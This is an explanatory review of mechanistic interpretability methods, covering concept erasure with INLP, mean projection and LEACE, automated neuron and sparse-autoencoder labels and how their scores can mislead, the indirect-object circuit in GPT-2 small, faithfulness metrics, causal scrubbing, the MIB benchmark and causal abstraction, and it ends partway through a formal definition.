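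The opposite error is also possible. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that the probe's direction usually includes other information that correlates with the property. Suppose the restaurant classifier stores each review as two numbers, the first +1 or −1 for service and the second +1 or −1 for food, and its output depends only on the service number. A researcher trains a food probe on reviews that either praise both, (1, 1), or criticise both, (−1, −1).

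The second number alone would separate these reviews perfectly, but common training methods search for the direction with the widest gap between the two classes, which here is the diagonal, w = (0.71, 0.71). Erasing it turns both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0). This also destroys the information about service, so the classifier fails and the researcher wrongly concludes that it relied on food. On a mixed review, (1, −1), w·x is already 0, so the erasure changes nothing and the food information remains.

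Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the property's own features predict it perfectly, as long as the correlated features also separate the classes among the examples closest to the boundary. In their experiments, INLP removed more useful information as the correlation grew stronger, until the classifier was guessing at random. When the original classifier did not use the property, INLP made it either start using the property or become less accurate.

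Removing random directions doesn't control for this problem, because random directions don't single out service as the food probe does. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels for the erased property and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered almost completely for every property except grammatical role, where it reached only 74%. They take recovery as evidence that the missing property can account for the damage, though they acknowledge that the erasure may also have removed other things. This control would be misleading in the restaurant example, because a classifier that had lost its information about service could use the correct food labels instead and recover most of its accuracy, like the retrained classifier in the ROAR example.

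In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the experiment with INLP and two gentler methods. Mean projection removes only one direction per class, from the average vector of all the other words to the average vector of the words in that class. LEACE also removes about one direction per class, and there is a proof that no linear probe can recover the property afterwards. The table gives the percentage of words that BERT predicted correctly after each erasure, with the result for random directions in brackets. Without erasure, the figure was 94.1%.

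| Method | Grammatical role | Part of speech, 45 classes | Part of speech, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones for two of the three properties. INLP needed to remove 779 and 765 directions for these, and the vectors have only 768 dimensions, so almost nothing was left of the vectors in either case. The gentler methods support the conclusion that BERT uses all three properties, but the effect they find is much smaller. Erasing the 12-class part of speech caused a drop of 32 points in the original experiment but only 4 to 7 points with the gentler methods, so most of the original damage seems to have come from the method of erasure.

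However, a gentler method can't solve the problem of correlated properties. As long as the restaurant classifier's service number is intact, a probe can use it to guess the opinion of the food, so any method that stops probes from reading that opinion must also damage the service number. As with tests that change the input, the researcher needs texts in which the two properties vary independently. Such texts may be hard to write for properties like grammatical role and word order.

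### Labels for single neurons

With a probe, the researcher chooses a property and looks for it in the activations. Researchers can also start with an activation and ask what it responds to. A neuron here is a single number in one of the network's layers, and it fires when that number is above zero. A typical neuron label is "days of the week".

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. GPT-4 first receives the passages on which a neuron fires most strongly, along with the neuron's value at each token (a word or part of a word), and writes a short label. Then GPT-4 receives the label without the values and predicts how strongly the neuron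 will fire at each token of other passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values, so a perfect label scores 1.

Most labels scored badly, with an average of 0.147 in the tenth layer. But OpenAI reported in its announcement of the work that more than 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8. A score that high means that, according to GPT-4, the label accounted for most of what made the neuron fire strongly.

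The simulation score is an observational test, because nothing in GPT-2 XL changes. Bills and colleagues also had an interventional version, in which they replaced the neuron's values with the predicted ones while the model was running. Its score is

1 − (change in output with predicted values) / (change in output with the neuron's average value)

If substituting the predicted values for the neuron's real ones changes GPT-2 XL's output probabilities by 0.005 on some measure of distance, and fixing the neuron at its average changes them by 0.020, the label scores 0.75. This test took a lot of computation, so they mainly used the correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute.

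Even the interventional version tests only whether the label predicts the neuron's values closely enough to replace them, not what the network uses those values for. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that fires on full stops could be preparing the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. The label "full stops" would be correct in both cases. OpenAI acknowledged that the labels describe only a correlation and ignore how neurons affect later parts of the network.

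### How a wrong label gets a perfect score

Most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of text may contain nothing that activates a given neuron. Bills and colleagues therefore scored labels on a mix of passages, half chosen because the neuron fires strongly on them and half chosen at random.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) explains the weakness of this sample with a hypothetical neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". The score comes from ten passages, five on which the neuron fires strongly and five chosen at random. The first five all contain "2000", so the label is right about them. It is wrong only about passages containing "2001", which can appear only among the random five. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The label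 would get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time, even though one of the two numbers it names is wrong.

To catch the mistake, a tester has to use the label to choose the passages. Huang and colleagues measure *precision*, the share of texts matching the label that activate the neuron, and *recall*, the share of texts activating the neuron that match the label. For the "2000" neuron, a test with equal numbers of "2000" and "2001" passages gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

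Scores based on passages that strongly activate a feature favour labels that are too broad. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" would look perfect on the passages that activate the feature most strongly. It has high recall but low precision, because it also covers uses of "stop" that don't activate the feature.

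Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5, another OpenAI language model, list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and write a sentence around each one. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the rest.

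The labels had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored 0, so the labels did contain real information. But even neurons with labels among the best typically failed to fire on about a third of the texts that fitted the label, and half of the texts on which they fired had nothing to do with it. A label's original score was almost uncorrelated with its F1 (−0.1), although this is less surprising given that all 300 labels had original scores between 0.8 and 1.

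Some of the errors suggest what the neurons really respond to. The "days of the week" neuron also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it failed to fire on days that did not follow "on". A neuron labelled "small or minor changes" fired about as strongly on words such as "enormous" and "significant". In most cases, though, the neuron also responded to something coherent but unrelated to its label. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

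Huang and colleagues then trained a probe on several neurons to predict whether a text fits a label. F1 rose to 0.73 with 16 neurons whose labels were similar to the one being tested, compared with 0.69 for 16 random neurons. A probe can evidently find many concepts in almost any small set of neurons, which is another reason not to treat its accuracy as evidence about those particular neurons.

### Swapping the labelled neurons

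The second half of the study uses interchange interventions. If a group of neurons carries the concept of location, then copying their values from a run on "The capital of France is" into a run on "The capital of Canada is" should change the answer from Ottawa to Paris.

Huang and colleagues chose a few common concepts, including numbers, verbs, locations and people's names, which cover about 80,000 of the labels. They used two tasks for each concept. For numbers, the tasks were converting miles to kilometres and deciding whether one year comes before or after another. They used only inputs that GPT-2 XL answered correctly, and tested 256 pairs of inputs per task.

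They didn't expect one neuron to be enough, so they ranked the neurons in part of the network by how confidently their labels matched the concept and swapped the top 1%, then the top 6%, and so on up to 100%. They compared this ranking with a random one and with one that used no labels and ranked neurons by how closely their values tracked the concept in the test inputs.

Swapping all the neurons had a strong effect on every task, so the concepts did pass through them. But the neurons that GPT-4's labels picked out had about as much effect as randomly selected ones, except on the number tasks, where the labels did better than chance. Ranking neurons by correlation worked far better than using the labels on every task.

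Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the predicted way. In the first layer of GPT-2 XL, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the effect, but that is still about 1,300 of the layer's 6,400 neurons.

### Bad labels or the wrong units

The correlation ranking found neurons that mattered among the same neurons the labels were used to rank, which shows that the labels failed. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the correlation ranking used activations from the test inputs, while GPT-4 wrote its labels from general text. Still, it shows that an observational measure can be a good guide to where to intervene. The labels did badly partly because they poorly described when the neurons fire.

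The failure of single neurons is a separate problem that better labels would not fix. If a year is represented across 1,300 neurons, even a perfectly accurate label for one of them would fail a test that swaps only that neuron. The failure would show that the neuron doesn't determine the answer by itself, but the label might never have implied that it did. OpenAI had presented the labels as descriptions of what neurons respond to. Huang and colleagues tested the stronger claim that the neurons carry the concept to the output, because people would need this to be true to edit a model or control its behaviour.

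Huang and colleagues also doubt that ordinary language is suitable for such labels. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contain the phrase "related to". One label is "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on 1995. A tester has to decide this before judging whether the label is right, and the measured precision partly depends on that decision. Huang and colleagues would prefer a formal notation such as a programming language.

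### Sparse autoencoder features

Researchers have mostly responded to polysemantic neurons by looking for better units to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts a model's activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number is called a feature, and researchers hope that each feature stands for only one concept.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard form. From an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes the features h and then a reconstruction x̂:

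h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training chooses the matrices W and the vectors b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of all the features, which pushes the autoencoder to use as few as possible. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms.

A large autoencoder has tens of thousands of features, so researchers again rely on language models to label and score them. Many of the early scores used the same mixture of strongly activating and random passages. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also reports scores on random passages alone. These scores were much lower, but the features still scored higher than the alternatives in the study, which suggests that features are easier to describe than other units.

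Two newer tests require less computation than predicting an activation for every token. In detection, a language model uses the label to classify which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given passages with certain tokens marked and classifies whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

### High scores for a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores depend on the model having learned anything. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they made versions with random numbers in place of the trained weights. They then trained sparse autoencoders on all the versions and had a language model label and score 100 features from each autoencoder.

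In many settings, the random networks' fuzzing scores were close to the trained network's. The random networks scored noticeably lower in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model new random noise each time a word appeared, even if the word was repeated. Scores fell almost to chance, so the test does not always produce high scores.

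The labels for the random networks were probably correct. Even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that fires on the word "stop", and the label "the word stop" is then accurate. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, this spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks, it generally stayed low, meaning that the features responded to only one or a few tokens.

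Labels for a random network's features score well, even though the network can't predict text and so its features have no competent behaviour to explain. This is an extreme case of the gap between encoded and used information. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers always report the score for a random network too, because a label score of 0.8 means little if an untrained network gets 0.78. They don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

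### Testing the scores themselves

A score should at least distinguish a correct label from one that is too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a neuron that fires on pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Their third measure, intersection over union, is the number of pictures that both fit the label and make the neuron fire, divided by the number that do at least one.

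| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and precision can't distinguish "pet" from "dog". Intersection over union gives a perfect score only to "pet".

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks. In the first, they remove a neuron's correct label from a random half of the inputs it fits, which makes the label too narrow. In the second, they add the label to random inputs until it covers twice as many, which makes it too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases, and they pass a measure if this happens for more than 90% of neurons.

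Only five of 18 measures clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation passes when the inputs are a uniform random sample. With the mixture of strongly activating and random inputs, making the label too broad lowered the score for only 60% of real neurons. This explains how labels with scores above 0.8 could have an F1 of 0.56. The mixture also did worse on neurons whose correct label is known, such as those in the output layer of an image classifier.

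Measures that fail these checks remain in use. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a language model designed so that only a few neurons are active at a time. To score each neuron's label, GPT-4o-mini uses it to classify ten passages on which the neuron fires and ten on which it is silent. The average score is 0.866, compared with 0.565 for a small conventional model and 0.5 for guessing. This score is close to what Oikarinen and colleagues call balanced accuracy, which failed their check for labels that are too broad.

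The reason is the same as with "2001". Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000 and its label fits two in 1,000, including that one. The label is right about all ten active passages, and the ten silent ones will include, on average, only 0.01 that fit it. Its expected score is 99.95%, although the neuron stays silent on half of the passages the label fits. The sparse model's higher score is still good evidence that its neurons are easier to label than a conventional model's, since both models' labels were tested the same way. But a score of 0.866 can't be read as the accuracy of the labels.

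All of these scores, including the five that pass, measure whether a label predicts when a neuron or feature is active. To test what a feature does, the researcher has to change it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduces intervention scoring, which judges a label by the effects of intervening on the feature. In 2025, Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed basing the label itself on the feature's effect on the model's output. OpenAI's full-stop neuron might then get the label "makes a capital letter more likely".

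There is no agreed way to score output-based labels. Oikarinen and colleagues check only labels that describe inputs, and *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) leaves the rigorous evaluation of output-based labels to future work. Output-based labels are harder to score because a feature's effect depends on the text and on the size of the change. A feature that makes a capital letter more likely after a full stop may do nothing in the middle of a word, and raising it far above its normal range can disrupt the output in ways unrelated to its ordinary role. A tester would have to specify both the text and the size of the change to get a definite prediction from the label.

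## A circuit in GPT-2 small and the choice of ablation

A label for one neuron explains little of how a network gets from its input to its answer, because many components contribute to each output. A circuit is a more ambitious explanation because it also has to describe what each component passes to the next. The most studied circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence.

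The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A short algorithm solves it by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other.

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the model's *logit difference* on each sentence. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next word before turning the scores into probabilities. The logit difference here is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The model gives the correct name the higher score in 99.3% of the sentences.

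### From the repeated name to the answer

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The proposed circuit contains 26 of them.

At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. *Induction heads*, which rely on *previous token heads*, supply the same signal by a longer route. At the last word of the prompt, four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) pick up this signal and send it to three *name mover heads*, which attend less to "John" as a result. The name movers attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two *negative name mover heads* lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the model's loss when it makes a confident mistake.

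Wang et al. found the heads by working backwards from the output with a form of interchange intervention called *path patching*. For each head, they ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced that head's activation with its value on the same template filled with three unrelated names. They held every other head at its original value, so the change reached the output without passing through other heads. Patching sharply lowered the logit difference for three heads, the name movers, and raised it for two, the negative name movers. They then patched the paths leading into the name movers, found the S-inhibition heads, and continued in this way towards the input.

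Path patching shows that a head matters on a given path, but not what it does there, so each proposed role needed its own test. The S-inhibition heads, for example, could pass on the repeated name itself or its position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues built sentences in which these two signals conflict, and copied the heads' outputs from those sentences into ordinary runs. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

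| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The results roughly follow the formula 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where each signal counts as 1 if original and −1 if reversed, and a random name counts as 0. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of name. When both are reversed, the model predicts "John" over "Mary" almost as strongly as it had predicted "Mary" over "John".

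The circuit also predicts that if the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. In one test prompt, John and Mary go to a store, an extra sentence mentions Mary again, and John then gives somebody a bottle of milk. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 23% of prompts like this, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

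### Heads that take over

To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although losing these heads should have ruined the answer. Other heads, which normally contribute little, had started to copy the name. The researchers selected eight of these and called them *backup name mover heads*. The negative heads also became less negative.

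Invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the contributions to the logit difference are as follows:

| Heads | Before ablation | After ablating the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3.0 | 0 |
| Backup name movers | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Negative name movers | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| Everything else | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.3 |

The name movers contribute 3.0 of the 3.5, yet ablating them lowers the total by only 0.2. A tester who looked only at the total would conclude that they hardly matter. *Copy Suppression* (2023) calculates each later component's share of such a recovery by dividing its change by the total change. Here the backups gained 1.6 and the negative heads 1.2, so they account for 57% and 43% of the recovery, respectively.

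Researchers call this *self-repair*, and it occurs in more than one task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when a language model is recalling facts, ablating one attention layer makes another increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of general text and found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. The repair was incomplete, so ablating those heads still caused a small but noticeable change in the output. A head may therefore contribute a lot even if ablating it has little effect, so a tester should measure both its direct contribution and the effect of ablating it.

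### Sufficient but not necessary

Suppose a model has two separate chains of heads, P and Q. Either chain alone gives a logit difference of 3.5, and both together give no more. P is *sufficient*, because the model still succeeds with everything except P ablated, but it isn't *necessary*, because the model also succeeds with only P ablated. The "A or B" classifier has the same structure, with words in place of chains of heads. A researcher who found only P would have a circuit that reproduces the model's performance perfectly but leaves out half of the mechanism.

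Wang and colleagues use three criteria to detect such omissions. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when every head outside the circuit C is ablated, and let M be the whole model.

"Interpretability in the Wild" defines *faithfulness* more narrowly than Jacovi and Goldberg do. A circuit is faithful if the difference between the model's score and its own, |F(M) − F(C)|, is small. P meets this criterion because its difference is 0.

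*Completeness* requires that the circuit C and the model M score similarly when the same heads are removed from both. For every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. P fails when K includes all of its heads, because the circuit then has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still has Q and scores 3.5.

A circuit satisfies *minimality* if, for each head v in it, there is a set K of other heads in the circuit such that removing v makes a large difference once K has been removed. In the circuit made of P and Q, removing one head of P changes nothing while Q is still there. After Q is removed, removing that head lowers the score from 3.5 to 0, so the head belongs in the circuit.

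In GPT-2 small, the 26 heads gave a logit difference within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87% of its performance. Every head passed the minimality test with an effect of at least 1%, though some effects were not much larger. The completeness results were worse. Random sets and whole classes of heads produced small differences, but when Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging sets, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit must therefore be missing something substantial. The damaging sets mixed heads of several kinds, and nobody could identify what they had in common.

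A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model, closer than the full circuit did, so it was better by faithfulness alone. But it failed the completeness test when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads, while the full circuit passed. Both circuits did about equally badly when the sets were chosen by targeted search.

### Causal scrubbing

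Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but not what information the heads inside it carry. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a procedure that tests both. Any hypothesis about a network implies that some activations could take other values without changing the behaviour. The procedure makes all of those replacements together and measures how much of the performance remains.

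The tester draws the hypothesis as a diagram of the activations that matter and labels each one with the property of the input it carries. For each input, a program starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces any activation the diagram leaves out with the value from a random input. For each activation the diagram includes, it chooses another input that has the same value for the stated property, then repeats the process for everything that feeds into that activation. When one head feeds two later heads, each later head gets its own copy of the earlier head's output, so the two copies can come from different inputs.

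One hypothesis is that the S-inhibition heads carry only the position of the repeated name. To test it, scrubbing would replace these heads' activations with those from sentences that have other names in the same positions. The table above shows that this one swap lowers the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45, a loss of 31%, so the hypothesis is incomplete.

This is a demanding standard. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained to have mostly zero weights, which is meant to simplify their circuits, and reports that even these circuits are not fully faithful under causal scrubbing. It tests them by replacing activations with averages, a much easier test to pass.

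But causal scrubbing can also be too lenient. A hypothesis that everything matters always passes, because it leaves nothing to replace. A score therefore means little unless we also know how much the hypothesis ruled out.

The procedure is also affected by correlations in the data it samples from. Suppose the restaurant classifier goes entirely by the service, and we test the wrong hypothesis that it goes by the food. Scrubbing would replace each review with another that has the same opinion of the food. Opinions of food and service match in 95 of the 100 reviews, so the replacement usually has the same opinion of the service too, and the label stays the same about 91% of the time. If the two opinions varied independently among the replacements, the label would stay the same 50% of the time.

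### One circuit, many scores

The 87% may reflect how Wang and colleagues measured the circuit as well as the circuit itself. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) listed six choices involved in such a measurement, including what to ablate, what to replace it with and at which positions in the text. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. They then rescored the IOI circuit using different methods.

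| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between heads instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Replace activations with values from one prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Take the average over more prompts | Higher |
| Ablate at every position instead of the positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average the percentages instead of taking the percentage of the averages | Much higher |

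With connections ablated at the specified positions, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit favored the correct name more strongly than the model did. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because the original hypothesis is about connections, so this version represents it best.

The choice in the last row of the table can change a score a great deal. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 3 and 3. Both pairs average 3, so the circuit recovers 100%. But prompt by prompt it recovers 300% and 60%, which average 180%. If the model's logit difference on a prompt is only 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, that prompt alone scores 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

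Other choices change what is being tested as well as the score. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny network that the program Tracr built from a known algorithm, so the correct circuit was not in doubt. The network computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing that signal with its value from another input therefore changes nothing, so the connection looks unnecessary, but setting the signal to zero breaks the network.

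Earlier researchers had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit while testing search methods that used replacement, so the methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit to match the ablation, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

The same applies to GPT-2 small. The sentences with three unrelated names still need a name at the end, so averaging over them preserves whatever makes the model output a name at all. Someone who wants that mechanism in the circuit should ablate to zero, and someone who wants only the choice between the two names should use the average. Neither circuit is wrong, but the 87% applies only to the second circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, notes that existing codebases each use their own fixed ablation method, so scores from different papers aren't comparable.

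### Averages that cancel

Suppose a tester ablates one head on 100 prompts. Half begin "When Mary and John" and half begin "When John and Mary", and the correct completion is always "Mary".

| | "Mary and John" | "John and Mary" | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head intact | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Head ablated | 1.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

The average effect is zero, although the head changes the result on every prompt by 2. An average can also make an effect on some prompts look like an effect on all of them. If the ablation lowered the result by 2 in the first group and left the second unchanged, the average would fall by 1, and the tester might report a moderate effect on the whole task.

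*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, describes a real case of this. A sparse autoencoder feature seemed important for the IOI task on average, but its activations showed that it was involved only when the sentence began in the order "John and Mary". The note also covers steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations to push its answers in one direction. The average moved smoothly in that direction, but a significant fraction of examples moved the opposite way.

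Faithfulness scores are also averages, so a circuit could reach 100% by overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on the rest. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and that it scores higher on the "John and Mary" order than on the other order. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) searched for a separate circuit for each prompt and found that scores still varied widely, so using one circuit for all prompts doesn't fully explain the variation. In one case the error was 0.267 with 31 connections and rose to around 80 when the circuit grew. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

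### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), makes results comparable by fixing the tasks, models and replacement inputs and keeping part of the test data private. It covers IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. One track scores methods for finding circuits, and the other scores methods for finding a single variable inside the model.

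In the circuit track, a method proposes circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. The benchmark replaces everything outside each circuit with activations from a paired input and computes

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. If the model scores 3.5, the empty circuit 0 and the proposed circuit 2.8, then f is 0.8. Two metrics summarise f over all sizes k:

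CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, measures how well a circuit does the task, and higher is better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, measures how far the circuit's behavior is from the model's, and 0 is best. If f is 1.5 over half the range of sizes and 0.5 over the other half, CPR is 1, the same value a perfect match would give, but CMD is 0.5. Leaving out the negative name movers can improve a circuit's CPR and worsen its CMD. CMD is therefore the more relevant metric for explaining what the model does.

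The best method overall in Mueller and colleagues' comparison was EAP-IG-inputs, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection instead of running the model separately for each one. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it has a CMD of 0.03, against 0.75 for random circuits. Measuring each connection's effect exactly can do worse. On IOI in Qwen 2.5, exact patching has a CMD of 0.49, against 0.02 for EAP-IG-inputs. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching, which is slow, was run on too few examples. They add that effects measured one at a time may not predict what happens when many connections are replaced at once. Backup heads are a clear example of the second problem.

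Several later methods have beaten this baseline on one metric or the other. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition in which they see no clear winner. Averaging the scores of four methods gave the best CPR. On IOI in GPT-2 small it reached 2.43, against 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. Another team did especially well on CMD, partly by dropping connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, its CMD was 0.45, much worse than the baseline's 0.14.

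*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that the attribution method RelP achieved the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two, but it compares RelP only with the benchmark's original baselines. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its own method, JuntaLearner, with the recent Matryoshka Attribution. Matryoshka Attribution does better on CPR, and JuntaLearner does better on CMD. The paper attributes most of the CPR lead to overshoot, meaning circuits with an f above 1. Although this comparison comes from JuntaLearner's developers, overshoot is a real weakness of CPR.

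The ranking can differ outside the benchmark. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared EAP-IG with ACDC, an older method that removes connections one at a time by patching. On the four larger models tested, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as ACDC's kept only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's kept 79–99%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections to do comparably well. This study used another task and scored accuracy at a fixed circuit size, so it doesn't contradict the benchmark, but it is a reason not to treat the leaderboard as a general ranking.

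The benchmark's other track scores methods by interchange intervention accuracy. For instance, to test whether a method has found where a model stores the carried 1 in an addition, the tester runs the model on 17 + 25 and replaces the value of that part with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If the method has found the right part, the answer should change from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the activations that make such swaps succeed, did best among the original methods. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. No method reliably found the carried 1, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have such a variable or may store it in a form that these methods can't find.

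In the competition, two methods that extended distributed alignment search with non-linear functions scored higher on several tasks. For the variable that stores a city's continent in Llama 3.1, average accuracy rose from 75% to 84%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough function can find variables that the model doesn't contain. Other researchers had already got passing scores on the IOI task with untrained networks.

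## Does a network carry out a proposed algorithm?

A circuit shows which components produce a behaviour, whereas an algorithm specifies the quantities a network computes to reach its answer. Different algorithms can give the same answers, so a network that is always right could be following any of them. Under the theory of causal abstraction, for a network to follow a particular algorithm, both must give the same output whenever someone changes a variable in the algorithm and makes the matching change in the network.

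### Adding three digits

Take again a network that adds three numbers, here the digits x, y and z. The proposed algorithm is

S = x + y

total = S + z

To test it, we have to say where the network stores S. Consider two small networks. Network A computes h₁ = x + y and h₂ = z, and its output is h₁ + h₂. Network B computes h₁ = x + y, h₂ = x + y + z and h₃ = z, but its output is just h₂. Geiger, Lu and colleagues use network B as a warning in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). Both networks give the correct output for all 1,000 possible inputs, and in both, h₁ is the obvious place to look for S.

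We now run each network on 1, 2, 3 (the base input), but replace h₁ with its value on 4, 5, 6 (the source input). In the algorithm, S changes from 3 to 9, so the total should be 9 + 3 = 12. Network A gives 12, but Network B still gives 6 because its output doesn't depend on h₁.

| Base | Source | Predicted output | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 9 | 9 | 15 |
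| 0, 7, 1 | 9, 9, 4 | 19 | 19 | 8 |
| 2, 2, 5 | 1, 3, 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

On these four swaps, A has an IIA of 100% and B has 25%. B passes the last one only because 2 + 2 and 1 + 3 are equal, so the swap changes nothing. Across all one million combinations of base and source, B's IIA is 6.7%, which is the chance that two random inputs have the same x + y.

A probe would read x + y from network B's h₁ with perfect accuracy, although the network never uses it.

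### The definition

*Causal Abstraction*, whose journal version appeared in 2025, writes the condition as

τ(Solve(L_I)) = Solve(H_ω(I))

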